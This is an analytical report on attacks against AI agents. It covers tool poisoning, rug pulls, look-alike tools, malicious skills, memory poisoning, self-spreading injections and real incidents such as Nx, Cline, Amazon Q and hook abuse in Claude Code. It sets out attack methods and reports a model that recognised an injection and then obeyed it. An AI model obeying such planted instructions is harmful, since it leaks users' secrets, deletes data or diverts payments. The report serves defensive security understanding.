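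A low average can also hide a setting in which every attack succeeds. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)* lists a success rate of 100 percent against all five models, including Opus 4.6. Fifteen cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the owner of an agent that reads a group chat has more reason to worry than the overall figure of 10.7 percent suggests.

Researchers also define a successful attack differently. Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the agent finished its legitimate tool calls and then made one more, to a logging tool that the attacker controlled. In their main experiment, the attacker planted the instruction in a tool's description rather than in an email or web page. They reported success rates from 62.64 to 100 percent, but only for combinations of models and servers in which the tools worked properly. The models were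 older ones, such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The same agents would produce lower rates if success required the attacker to receive a usable password, or if every test in which a tool failed counted as a failed attack.

The attacker's skill also affects test results. A fixed set of hostile texts makes models easier to compare because each faces the same test, but developers can train against those texts once they know them. An adaptive attacker more closely resembles a determined criminal, but a weak one will make any model look safe.

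Comparisons are therefore most useful when the test, the number of attempts and the safeguards stay the same, as in Gray Swan's series. Even from that series, the manufacturer would learn only that one model is harder to hijack than another in that test. To estimate its own risk, the manufacturer would have to test its own agent with its four tools, its standing instructions and realistic supplier emails.

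### The claim that only 11 percent of agents withstood a hostile document

Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (June 2026) carried the subtitle "Only 11% Survive a Single Hostile Document". It was about a review of 100 production agents. Nobody tested the agents by sending each one a malicious document, though the subtitle would naturally lead a reader to assume that someone had and that 89 agents had obeyed it.

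The figure comes from the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), which Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov published on 3 June 2026 in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*. They scored 100 agents for attack surface (how easily someone could compromise the agent), blast radius (how much damage would follow) and defence controls. Adversa AI, which leads the project, describes AIRQ as "not a penetration test or hands-on security audit".

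Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* says the scores come from public documents. A series of AI programs collects vendors' documentation, lists of known vulnerabilities and published research, then scores each agent in its default configuration. Other AI programs check the scores against the evidence, and people review whatever these programs flag and approve the final list.

The 11 percent, which the project calls "Fortified Leaders", are agents that scored at least 5 out of 10 for attack surface and at least 7 out of 15 for defence. Another 33 percent also reached the defence threshold and were left out only because their attack surface was smaller. By AIRQ's standard, 44 percent were therefore adequately defended. The other 56 percent had weak defences, made up of 40 percent with a large attack surface and 16 percent with a small one.

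The claim about the hostile document comes from a different finding in the same report, which Tech Times combined with the 11 percent. Neelou and colleagues found the lethal trifecta in nearly all the agents, and concluded that one hostile document "can compromise almost any agent in production". Adversa AI's press release, *AIRQ* (2026), put the share at 98 percent and called those agents critically vulnerable. But AIRQ applies this label to any agent with the three features, even one with good defences whose model resists every injection. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) was more careful, reporting that nearly all the agents "carry the conditions" for a takeover by one document.

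A low defence score can also mean that a vendor has published little. AIRQ limits the credit it gives for controls that outsiders can't verify, and Adversa AI acknowledges that this penalises closed products with strong defences. An agent scores worse on attack surface if researchers have published successful attacks on it. Popular products attract more research, so they may look more exposed than products nobody has examined.

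Adversa AI has a commercial interest in the result because it sells red-teaming (staged attacks to find weaknesses) and software that controls what agents do in operation. Contributors from other organisations also worked on AIRQ, and the scoring rules are public, so outsiders can check them. Under those rules, one headline finding is partly circular. Neelou and colleagues report that whether an agent executes tools explains 76 percent of the variation in blast radius. But blast radius is itself a score based on the agent's ability to run code, change files, use the network and deploy software, most of which an agent does through tools.

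AIRQ is more useful for showing where access and weak protection occur together. Coding agents and agents that operate a computer had the largest attack surfaces and blast radii and the weakest defences. Neelou told Help Net Security that employees can usually sign up for these products themselves, so the products often enter a company without the review a large software purchase would get.

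## Attacks through tools, add-ons, memory and other agents

The forged invoice can only work during the job in which the agent reads it. But an attacker who can write to a tool description, a skill, the agent's own notes or another agent's messages can leave an instruction that takes effect much later.

The November 2026 review by Truong-Le and colleagues describes this delay as part of a six-stage lifecycle. An attacker inserts hostile content, the agent comes across it, the model treats it as an instruction or evidence, and the agent acts on it. The content may then persist or spread until someone detects it and cleans up. The most common combination in their data, with 33 attacks, is content in a tool's description that takes effect when the agent selects or calls a tool. Another 28 attacks use outside content that takes effect as soon as the agent processes it, as the forged invoice does.

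They sort their 284 attacks into eight classes.

| Class | Attacks | What the attacker manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, MCP and actions | 70 | The descriptions, names or behaviour of tools |
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 | Web pages, emails and other content the agent reads |
| Skills and the supply chain | 51 | Add-ons, software packages and services the agent depends on |
| Memory and retrieval | 34 | Stored notes, or documents the agent searches |
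| Computer-use and coding agents | 24 | The route from a model's output to commands, clicks and file changes |
| Backdoors | 19 | A hidden behaviour that waits for a trigger, such as one trained into the model |
| Multi-agent attacks | 18 | Messages from one agent to another |
| Goals and planning | 11 | The way an agent divides a task into steps |

These totals depend heavily on what counts as a separate attack. Two people coded the sources independently and found 280 and 251 attacks, but only 164 appeared on both lists before the team settled the differences.

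### Poisoned tool descriptions

Suppose the manufacturer connects the accounts-payable agent to an outside MCP server that offers a currency converter. The harness puts the converter's description into the context at the start of every job, even when no invoice needs converting. If the server's owner has hidden an instruction in the description, the model reads that instruction before any invoice. This attack is called tool poisoning, and it lasts as long as the server stays connected.

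*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested whether agent frameworks offer any protection. These frameworks, such as LangChain, are ready-made software for building a harness. The researchers, who work for the software company Dynatrace, ran 18 models in 11 frameworks and through OpenAI's programming interface with no framework. They tested each model in each setup against 45 attack scenarios on 22–24 July 2026, for a total of 9,720 combinations.

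In each test, the agent had five legitimate tools for handling files and making web requests, a folder containing a planted secret, and a connection to a malicious server. A user asked for something harmless. The researchers then checked whether the agent had read the protected file, whether it had made a call containing the secret or the address of their collecting server, and whether that server had received anything.

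With one attempt per combination, the attack success rate was 22.9 percent. A second full run differed by 0.1 percentage points. But the successful attacks varied widely in seriousness. Of the 2,113 successes, 255 delivered the secret to the collecting server, and another 487 reached that server without the secret. Most of the other 1,371 were calls to tools on the malicious server, which only recorded the call. A real attacker running that server would have received whatever the call contained, so such attacks could probably achieve more than 255 thefts, though fewer than 2,113.

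| Attack success rate | Models |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | Claude Fable 5 (0.4%), Claude Opus 4.8 (1.5%), Claude Sonnet 5 (1.9%), DeepSeek-R1 (3.6%), Gemma 3 27B (4.1%) |
| 12–15% | GPT-5.5 (12.4%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (12.5%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (14.5%) |
| 21–35% | Mistral Large 2 (21.6%), GLM-5 (24.3%), Llama 4 Scout (28.1%), Qwen3-Next-80B (29.8%), Ministral 3 14B (34.3%) |
| 38–50% | GPT-OSS-120B (38.1%), Mistral Large 3 (43.7%), DeepSeek-V3.2 (44.0%), Llama 4 Maverick (44.1%), Amazon Nova Pro (49.7%) |

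Several of these models were already old in July. Mistral Large 2 and Nova Pro came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and the two Llama 4 models came out in the first half of 2025. The overall figure of 22.9 percent averages old and new models together, so a company would learn more from the row for the model it uses.

The choice of framework made much less difference. In nine of the 12 set-ups, attacks succeeded between 23.4 and 26.1 percent of the time. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6 percent, because it does not load two tools with the same name, which some scenarios required. AG2's rate was 4.6 percent because it rarely completed the outgoing call, though the model still requested it. smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code, had the highest rate, at 34.4 percent. None of the frameworks inspected the descriptions, so an agent's resistance came almost entirely from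 its model.

In four of its ten failures, Sonnet 5 identified the description as a prompt injection and then made the call anyway. Instructions hidden in invisible characters failed in all 209 tests, while instructions in Chinese or German that posed as a compliance requirement worked 66 percent of the time.

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library should pass on exactly what the MCP server supplies. Microsoft replied that an attacker would already have to control the server to exploit its AutoGen framework, and that its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. Trusting the server is reasonable when a company runs it itself, but less so when someone installs a stranger's server from a public registry.

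#### A poisoned tool that the agent never calls

A poisoned tool description can also make an agent misuse a different, legitimate tool. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read a file. The description of an unrelated tool misleads the agent into calling the legitimate file-writing tool instead, and the agent overwrites a security key. A monitor that checks for calls to suspicious tools misses the attack, because the agent never calls the poisoned tool.

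Li and colleagues automated the writing of such descriptions. One language model drafts a description, another judges whether it looks malicious, and a third tests it on sample requests. The first model uses the results to revise its draft, for up to three rounds. In the best setting, with GPT-3.5-turbo as the target, the attack success rate rose from 48.2 percent with handwritten descriptions to 84.2 percent with automated ones. One detection method flagged as few as 0.3 percent of the automated descriptions, although another flagged 22 percent or more.

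GPT-3.5-turbo dates from 2023, so its 84.2 percent success rate doesn't show how vulnerable current agents are. The other models were o1-mini, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three sizes of Qwen3, and all of them are now old too. The lowest rate was 7.4 percent, for the smallest Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode off. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the tool the attacker wanted, whether or not any harm followed.

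Reasoning made the attack work better, and this finding may remain relevant after these models are replaced. The attack's success rate against the middle-sized Qwen3 model rose from 28.8 to 69.9 percent when the researchers switched reasoning on. Li and colleagues suggest that a more capable model may be easier to manipulate through its tool descriptions. The July tests support this only in part. Twice as many attacks succeeded against Mistral Large 3 as against Mistral Large 2, but Anthropic's newer models resisted far better than its older ones. Shaikh and Montaruli think the developer's safety training matters more than a model's size or age. They acknowledge that some models' training data may have included similar attacks, since the scenarios came from published techniques.

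### Tools that change after approval

An engineer at the manufacturer might read the currency converter's description in March, find nothing wrong and approve it. But the server sends the description again in later sessions, so in June its owner can substitute a malicious one, which takes effect the next time the agent loads it. Security researchers call this a **rug pull**.

None of the frameworks Shaikh and Montaruli examined compares a tool's new description with the old one. A harness could store a fingerprint of the approved description and raise an alarm if the description changed. This check would miss a converter whose description stayed the same while the program behind it began copying invoices. Truong-Le and colleagues add that a tool can change owners, or start to depend on different software, after someone has reviewed it.

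Shaikh and Montaruli reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's software development kit, who replied that the program hosting the agent should review its tool calls. This leaves the review to frameworks such as LangChain, whose maintainers had already said that validation was not their responsibility.

### Look-alike tools

An attacker can also offer a tool that resembles a trusted one and wait for the agent to choose it. The tool's description needs no hidden instructions, so a scanner that looks for them would find nothing. The attack takes effect when a user asks for a task that both tools claim to do, and the danger lasts as long as both tools' servers are connected to the agent.

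*When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026) measured how closely the attacker's copy of a tool has to match the original. The agent had one honest tool, which fetched a dataset and stored it, and one tool from an attacker's server. The study varied the attacker's tool by name, description, and whether it accepted the same arguments as the honest tool. This gave 12 conditions, with 50 trials of each on five models. The table shows how often the agent chose the attacker's tool in five of the conditions.

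| What the attacker's tool had in common with the honest one | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Name and description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Name and arguments | 0% | 28% | 60% | 12% | 40% |
| Name, description and arguments | 6% | 100% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Arguments and purpose, with a different name and a claim of official approval | 0% | 50% | 42% | 4% | 20% |

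A familiar name alone barely helped the attacker, but three of the models chose a complete copy of a tool every time, even though half of the users' requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. Claude Sonnet 5 seldom chose the copy because it usually asked the user which tool to use. That's safer than guessing, but a user who sees two tools with the same name and description may not know which to choose.

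The 100 percent figures need some caution. If the model had no way to distinguish the tools and chose at random, it would have picked the attacker's only half the time, so some other feature of the test, perhaps the order of the tools, may have affected the choice. The experiment also covered only one task and two tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 are old models, and GPT-5.4 has newer successors. But a better model can't solve this problem by reading more carefully, because nothing in a tool's name, description or arguments proves who supplied it.

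### Malicious skills

An attacker can plant instructions, code or both in a skill. A skill's text is meant to instruct the agent, so a hostile instruction looks much like the rest of the file. The skill for foreign invoices might contain a correct explanation of withholding tax, followed by an instruction to send a copy of each invoice to an outside address "for the tax archive".

In Truong-Le and colleagues' data, 22 attacks planted in skill files take effect when the agent runs or builds code, and 11 when someone installs, loads or updates the skill. The malicious part may be in a companion script, in another package that the skill downloads, or on a remote server that the skill contacts. A scanner that reads only the main file would miss all of these. Some skills cause harm only under certain conditions, so a trial run might show nothing wrong.

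A malicious skill stays active until someone removes it, and its effects may remain afterwards in files it changed or programs it installed. A digital signature can prove who published a skill and that nobody has altered it since, but a dishonest publisher can sign a malicious skill. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists a case from January 2026 in which a skill packaged as a Word document led Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to leak files. Researchers have also found malicious skills in public circulation.

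### Poisoned memory

In memory poisoning, an attacker plants a false or hostile note that the agent will use in a later session. The forged invoice might fail to divert Friday's payment but still lead the agent to record that the packaging supplier has changed banks. When a genuine invoice arrives next month, the harness loads the note and the agent pays the fraudster.

How reliably a planted text returns depends on where it is stored. Brodt and colleagues distinguish an application's long-term memory, which it adds to every conversation, from a collection of documents or emails, which it searches when a question seems relevant. A hostile note in long-term memory returns every time, while a hostile email returns only when a search finds it, which is why the EchoLeak researchers covered so many office topics in one message.

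Of the 34 attacks on memory and retrieval in the review, 31 take effect when the agent recalls the content, and 15 aim at lasting control of the agent. Testers who plant an instruction and check only the next answer would miss most of these attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli recorded an 11.5 percent success rate for memory poisoning, but each of their tests was a single exchange, so the figure is a poor guide to the risk for agents that keep notes for months.

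### Messages that spread between agents

An agent that has accepted a hostile instruction can pass it on to other agents. The manufacturer's other agent enters new suppliers in the database. If it copies a poisoned description from a supplier's website, the accounts-payable agent will read the same text in the supplier's record. The attack takes effect when the receiving agent processes the text, and it can continue for as long as a copy remains where an agent will read it.

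In March 2024, researchers demonstrated a self-copying version called Morris II. According to Brodt and colleagues, a hostile email first entered an email assistant's store of messages. When the assistant later retrieved that email while writing a reply, the model included the hostile text in the reply. The recipient's assistant then stored the text and could repeat the process. That October, researchers demonstrated Prompt Infection, an attack that spread instructions among agents working together in one system.

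Checking each message separately may not be enough. Truong-Le and colleagues describe attacks in which messages that look harmless individually become malicious only when an agent combines them. All 18 of their multi-agent attacks involve propagation, but this is partly because of how they defined the class, so it doesn't show that hostile messages usually spread.

### Prompt injection as malware

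Brodt and colleagues, who include the security writer Bruce Schneier, argue that "prompt injection" has become too narrow a name for attacks like these. They propose **promptware**, meaning text, images or audio designed to make a language model behave like malicious software inside an application. Their account has seven stages, modelled on the "kill chain" that security analysts use to divide an intrusion into steps:

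1. **Initial access:** the hostile text enters the model's context.
2. **Privilege escalation:** the text gets the model to do something its training or instructions forbid, which is known as jailbreaking.
3. **Reconnaissance:** the model looks for the data and tools available to it.
4. **Persistence:** the text remains somewhere that the application will read again.
5. **Command and control:** the application fetches fresh orders from the attacker.
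6. **Lateral movement:** the attack reaches other agents, applications or users.
7. **Actions on objective:** the attacker gets the intended result, such as stolen data or a payment.

An attack can skip some stages. The forged invoice may need no jailbreak, since the agent's job is to pay invoices. But command and control requires persistence. In a demonstration from October 2024, instructions saved in ChatGPT's memory told it to keep checking a GitHub page for commands, which the attacker could change without attacking again.

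The paper examines 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026. Its abstract says at least 21 of them went through four or more stages, while its introduction says at least 15. The table of cases lists 22, which supports the higher figure. Nearly all the cases include access, escalation and a final action, so a fourth stage separates the longer attacks from the rest. All 22 of these attacks persisted or spread: 17 persisted and 11 spread, including 6 that did both.

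"Persistence" and "spread" both cover a wide range of attacks. Nine of the 17 persistent attacks, including EchoLeak, persisted only in that a hostile email or document stayed where a search might find it again. Six were persistent in the stronger sense that the attack returned without a search. In four of the 11 cases of spread, an agent used its permissions to reach something else, such as another application on the same device. Only four, including Morris II and Prompt Infection, passed hostile text from one agent or victim to the next.

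Brodt and colleagues see a steady increase in the number of stages. None of the three cases from 2023 persisted or spread. In 2024, five of 12 persisted and three spread. From 2025 onwards, 12 of 21 persisted and eight spread. Part of the increase comes from new features, because attackers couldn't poison a chatbot's memory before chatbots had memory. But Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers, who have good reason to show something new. The table is better evidence that persistence and spread are possible in widely used products than that criminals are using these techniques more often.

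### Ordinary flaws around the model

An attacker can sometimes control an agent without writing any text for the model to read. In July 2026, Manifold Security disclosed such a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, which works in the user's logged-in accounts. The Hacker News (2026) examined the extension's code and confirmed the finding.

The extension has nine built-in tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. It starts a task when it detects a click on a particular part of the claude.ai website. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a program, but the extension didn't check this. Any other extension with permission to run code on claude.ai could therefore forge the click, and Claude would start the task as if the user had asked for it.

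By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but if the user had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran without approval. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the first case and 9.6 in the second. The attacker needed a malicious extension already installed in the victim's browser and could choose only from the nine tasks. The choice of Claude model made no difference because the fault was in Claude's extension. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would have received a request that appeared to come from its user.

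Anthropic had introduced the nine-task limit to fix an earlier flaw, ClaudeBleed, which the security company LayerX found in April. ClaudeBleed let another extension give Claude any instruction, so Anthropic restricted outside callers to fixed tasks. Manifold reported the forged click on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, but the same code was still present eight versions later, and there was no patch as of 14 July. The extension, now called Claude in Chrome, left beta testing in August, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026). In *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, Borah (2026) wrote in September that ClaudeBleed was closed but did not mention the forged click.

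Extensions have caused similar problems in other products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reported in September that a single extension could hijack AI features in five products built on Chromium, the software underlying Chrome and many other browsers. In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described how an extension could run code outside the browser. Claude Dispatch let people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that runs commands on their computer. An extension that controlled claude.ai could also send work, and so run code on any machine signed in to the same account. An employee who used a personal Claude account at work could therefore have exposed the office computer through an extension installed at home. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman, whose company works on the security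 of extensions and agents, argues that other Claude features share its design.

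## Attacks on agents recorded outside the laboratory

Researchers staged both EchoLeak and AgentCorruption, and neither has a known victim. Reports of attacks by people other than researchers are harder to interpret, because a "real-world attack" can mean anything from a joke on a personal website to a theft. It helps to sort the evidence into four grades, illustrated here with the forged invoice.

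| Grade | What the evidence shows | The forged invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher demonstration | The attack works in a staged test | Researchers make a copy of the agent pay an account they own |
| Hostile content found online | Somebody has published instructions aimed at agents | An analyst finds the invoice, with its hidden passage, on a website |
| Attempt on a live agent | Somebody delivered the attack to an agent in real use, even if it failed | The agent reads the invoice but pays the correct account |
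| Confirmed harm | A victim lost data, money or control of a machine | The fraudster receives the money |

### Hostile instructions on the open web

In April 2026, Google published a report on its search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2–3 billion web pages each month. A program first picked out pages with phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "if you are an AI". Google then used its Gemini model to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the surrounding page, and people checked the results.

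Most of the initial matches were false alarms, such as research papers and blog posts about prompt injection. Many of the genuine injections were pranks, including one that told AI assistants to change their tone. Some website owners wanted assistants to recommend their business over others. Others wanted to keep agents away, including one who sent them to a page that never finished loading. A few injections aimed to steal data, but the example Google gave was a website author's experiment. Others told the agent to delete the user's files, but Google thought these were unlikely to work.

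The number of malicious pages grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the page counts, so the increase could have been a handful of pages or thousands. Google judged the attackers' skill to be low because it had seen little use of the data-theft prompts that researchers published in 2025. It expected the attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

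The search method may have lowered that estimate of attackers' skill. A search for familiar phrases finds careless attackers most easily and would have missed the EchoLeak email, which never mentioned AI. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and contains no private email, which is where the accounts-payable agent would encounter an attacker.

Unit 42 had reached a more alarming conclusion in March, writing that indirect prompt injection is "no longer merely theoretical but is being actively weaponized". It described 12 cases from the web and 22 techniques for hiding or wording the instructions. One page carried instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, another to buy running shoes, and a third to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Across all its detections, the most common aim was to make the model produce irrelevant output (28.6 percent), followed by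 destroying data (14.2 percent) and getting past an AI content moderator (9.5 percent). Like Google, Unit 42 did not say how many pages it used to calculate these percentages.

Unit 42 rates severity by what the injected text instructs an agent to do, so a web page with instructions for an agent to delete its database counts as critical even if no agent with a database ever reads it. The most determined attempt was a scam advertisement for "military glasses", which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. Its page contained 24 injection attempts meant to make an AI ad checker approve the ad. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had succeeded against an ad checker in use.

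Later reports describe more purposeful attackers. In April, the security company Forcepoint found ten injections on live websites, whose aims included financial fraud and stealing access keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. In July, another security company, Zscaler, documented two campaigns. One used a site that posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other used a site that impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the attackers had pushed both sites up the search rankings so that agents were more likely to find them.

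Some attackers now plant instructions aimed at defenders' AI tools. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reported in September that a hacking group had put a prompt about nuclear weapons in a malicious script. The group presumably hoped that a model asked to analyse the script would refuse to continue.

All of this is hostile content. It shows that people are trying to manipulate agents, but not that any agent obeyed.

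### The 340 percent figure

Many web pages state that prompt injection has risen by 340 percent, but they credit the figure to different organisations. Neither Google's study nor Unit 42's contains the figure. Unit 42 did not measure growth over time. Google found an increase about a tenth as large over three months, which would compound to about 200 percent over a year if the pace held.

A rise of 340 percent is therefore not absurd, but it means little without a starting number. Increases from 5 incidents to 22 and from 5,000 to 22,000 are both 340 percent. The figure also depends on what was counted. A company that sells a filter might count every suspicious phrase the filter blocks, and that total would rise as the company gained customers, even if attackers did nothing new. The figure is evidence of how fast attacks are growing only if a document gives the period, the starting number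 and the definition of an attack.

### Injection tools for sale

The security company Proofpoint found criminals on underground forums developing and advertising tools for indirect prompt injection. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month, according to IT Brief New Zealand. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described the same trade in August.

An advertisement shows that a seller expects to find buyers, but the tool may not work, and perhaps no one has used it successfully. Criminals also cheat one another, so the seller's claims may be false. Proofpoint itself said that attackers still rely heavily on established ways of deceiving people because these still work. A fraudster who can already persuade a clerk to change a supplier's bank details has little reason to pay for a tool that might persuade an agent.

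### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to its customers' agents

In early December 2026, a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had returned instructions meant for his AI agent, a clear attempt to attack a live agent (The Hacker News, *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents*, 2026).

After about an hour of normal use, the developer's requests to several Alibaba services began to fail. Some of the services returned a long block of English text, purportedly from an "analysis proxy", instead of an ordinary answer. The text contained a request for the agent to send back information that the developer's requests did not need: the computer's login name and public IP address, the developer's email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, operating instructions and permitted tools.

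He then checked whether someone was tampering with his connection. A separate program received the same text over a connection with a valid certificate for Alibaba's domain. The text appeared only when the request carried the exact identifying string of the official tool, and small changes to the string produced ordinary errors instead. These checks suggested that the text came from Alibaba's servers, though another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour.

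Alibaba Cloud confirmed on 2 December that it had sent the prompts. It called them a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by an agent's high rate of requests. It said it would use the information only for security and promised to stop returning such countermeasures as prompts. The explanation is incomplete, because the developer could get the prompt with a single request, although his earlier hour of heavy use may have flagged his account.

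The developer supplied none of the information, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. Alibaba has not said whether it received any. A cloud company has a legitimate interest in detecting abuse, so the motive differs from a thief's. But Alibaba tried to get the information by instructing the customer's agent instead of asking the customer. The manufacturer might tell its accounts-payable agent to distrust emails from strangers, but that rule wouldn't cover a reply from its own cloud provider.

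### Incidents involving coding agents

Coding agents are attractive targets because they can run commands on machines that hold valuable credentials. In May, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), in *Beyond source code*, urged defenders to treat the files these agents trust as potentially malicious. Google warned about attacks on coding agents in September. Coker (2026), in *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, reported that attackers were planting malware in the agents' project folders and selling stolen credentials for AI tools.

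Most of the known incidents are supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker tampers with software that the victim chooses to install.

#### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q is a coding agent that developers can add to their editor as an extension. In July 2025 an outsider used an access token with excessive permissions to add text to the extension's public source code. The text told the agent to wipe the user's files and delete their cloud resources. Amazon included the text in version 1.84.0, released on 17 July, and published a clean version a week later.

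AWS's security bulletin said that the malicious code reached users but failed to run because of a syntax error. The person responsible told the news site 404 Media that the error was deliberate and that the aim was to expose Amazon's poor security. The attempted attack on live agents caused no confirmed harm, but a destructive instruction got through the release process of a product with nearly a million installations.

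#### Nx, August 2025

Nx is a set of software-building tools that developers download from npm, a public library of packages. On 26 August 2025, attackers used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of Nx. They had obtained the token through an ordinary flaw in one of the project's automated jobs on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The job pasted the title of a proposed change into a command, so an outsider could run their own commands by putting them in a title.

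When a developer installed a malicious version, a script collected passwords, keys and tokens from the computer. It also looked for Claude Code, Google's Gemini tool and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with the usual permission checks switched off and told it to search the disk for cryptocurrency wallets and other secrets. The script then uploaded what it found to a public page under the victim's GitHub account. The security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 stolen secrets.

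The harm is well documented, but the agents' contribution was limited. The attackers were already running code on the victim's machine and could have used it to search the disk. Using an agent saved them from listing every place where a secret might be, and made the search look like the developer's own work. The malware started the agents and typed in the request, as the developer might have done, rather than tricking them with a hostile document.

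#### Cline, February 2026

Cline is another coding agent. Its developers had set up a separate agent, based on Claude, to sort the problem reports that anyone could file on GitHub. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that each report's title went directly into this agent's prompt and that the agent could run commands.

In the attack Khan described, an outsider files a report whose title contains an instruction. The sorting agent follows the instruction and installs the attacker's code. That code can't publish a new version of Cline, but it can plant files in a cache of reusable files that the sorting job shares with the job that publishes releases. When the publishing job next runs, it loads the planted files, which steal its credentials.

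Khan published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the sorting agent and replaced its credentials, but one publishing token remained valid. On 17 February someone used it to release a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw. Users downloaded that version about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours it was available. According to Khan, another person had found his test of the flaw and used the technique against Cline.

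If Khan is right, one line of text in a problem report led to unauthorised software being installed on many developers' machines. The damage was mild because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, though it has extensive access to its user's computer. Anyone with the same token could have published a version that stole passwords.

#### Malicious skills

In February 2026, the security company Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw, and found 341 malicious ones. Nearly all seemed to belong to one campaign. Many posed as useful tools and told the user to install another program first. On a Mac, that program was malware that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

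The security company ESET later examined a much larger collection of skills, 900,000 from public repositories. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* (2026) reported in July that ESET had found thousands of malicious skills and tens of thousands of suspicious ones. The malicious share was therefore about 1 percent at most, compared with 12 percent in Koi's check, but the two companies examined different collections and may have defined "malicious" differently. Neither figure measures how many people installed a malicious skill. A single popular one could do widespread damage even if many others were never used.

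#### Altered settings, November 2026

On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported on intrusions at cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe. According to CoinLab's *Google reports AI-tool tampering in attacks on crypto firms* (2026), Google tentatively linked them to a group it calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. Cornelißen's *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (2026) adds that Google associates the group with North Korea.

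The attackers first posed as recruiters on job sites, using profiles with AI-generated photographs. They invited their targets to an online meeting on a fake website, where they faked a technical problem and told the target to fix it by running a "diagnostic" script. The script gave the attackers access, and they then moved into the company's internal code repositories.

The attackers changed a project's settings file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When a developer started Claude Code in the project, it automatically downloaded a backdoor (a hidden means of access) that Google named SOMBERMEME. The attackers also named their GitHub tokens after Microsoft Copilot to make them look routine.

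Cornelißen points out that this required no flaw in Claude Code. The settings file can contain hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments, such as the start of a session. Anthropic's documentation recommends storing the file with the project so that a team shares the same settings. Anyone who can change the project can therefore run a command on the computer of everyone who starts Claude Code in it. The harness runs the hook, so the model's resistance to prompt injection offers no protection.

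The intrusions are confirmed, but CoinLab notes that the public account omits the victims' names and the amount stolen. It is also unclear how many developers received the backdoor through Claude Code after the initial break-in. In July, Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) had described worms that use the same kind of file to spread through an organisation's repositories, so the technique was not new in November.

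### Which of these attacks needed an agent

An attacker who can change a company's source code has many ways to run commands on its developers' machines. Developers routinely run build and installation scripts from shared projects, and criminals have abused both for years. If the cryptocurrency companies had banned Claude Code, the attackers could have hidden the download in one of those scripts instead. The settings file's advantage was that few reviewers thought to check it.

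Some incidents involve an agent in name only. In late October 2026, attackers distributed a malicious version of the Claude Code extension through the marketplace for the code editor Cursor. *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the extension added a login key for the attackers and sent them details of the computer. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) adds that it tried to open a connection that would let them control the machine. An extension for any other popular tool could have done the same.

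| Incident | Grade | What the agent contributed | Could an ordinary supply-chain attack have done the same harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Attempt on live agents | It would have carried out the deletions | Yes, with a script in the extension |
| Nx | Confirmed harm | It helped search for secrets | Mostly, since the script also stole secrets directly |
| Cline | Confirmed harm | It apparently gave the attacker the way in | Yes, but the attacker would have needed another way to steal the token |
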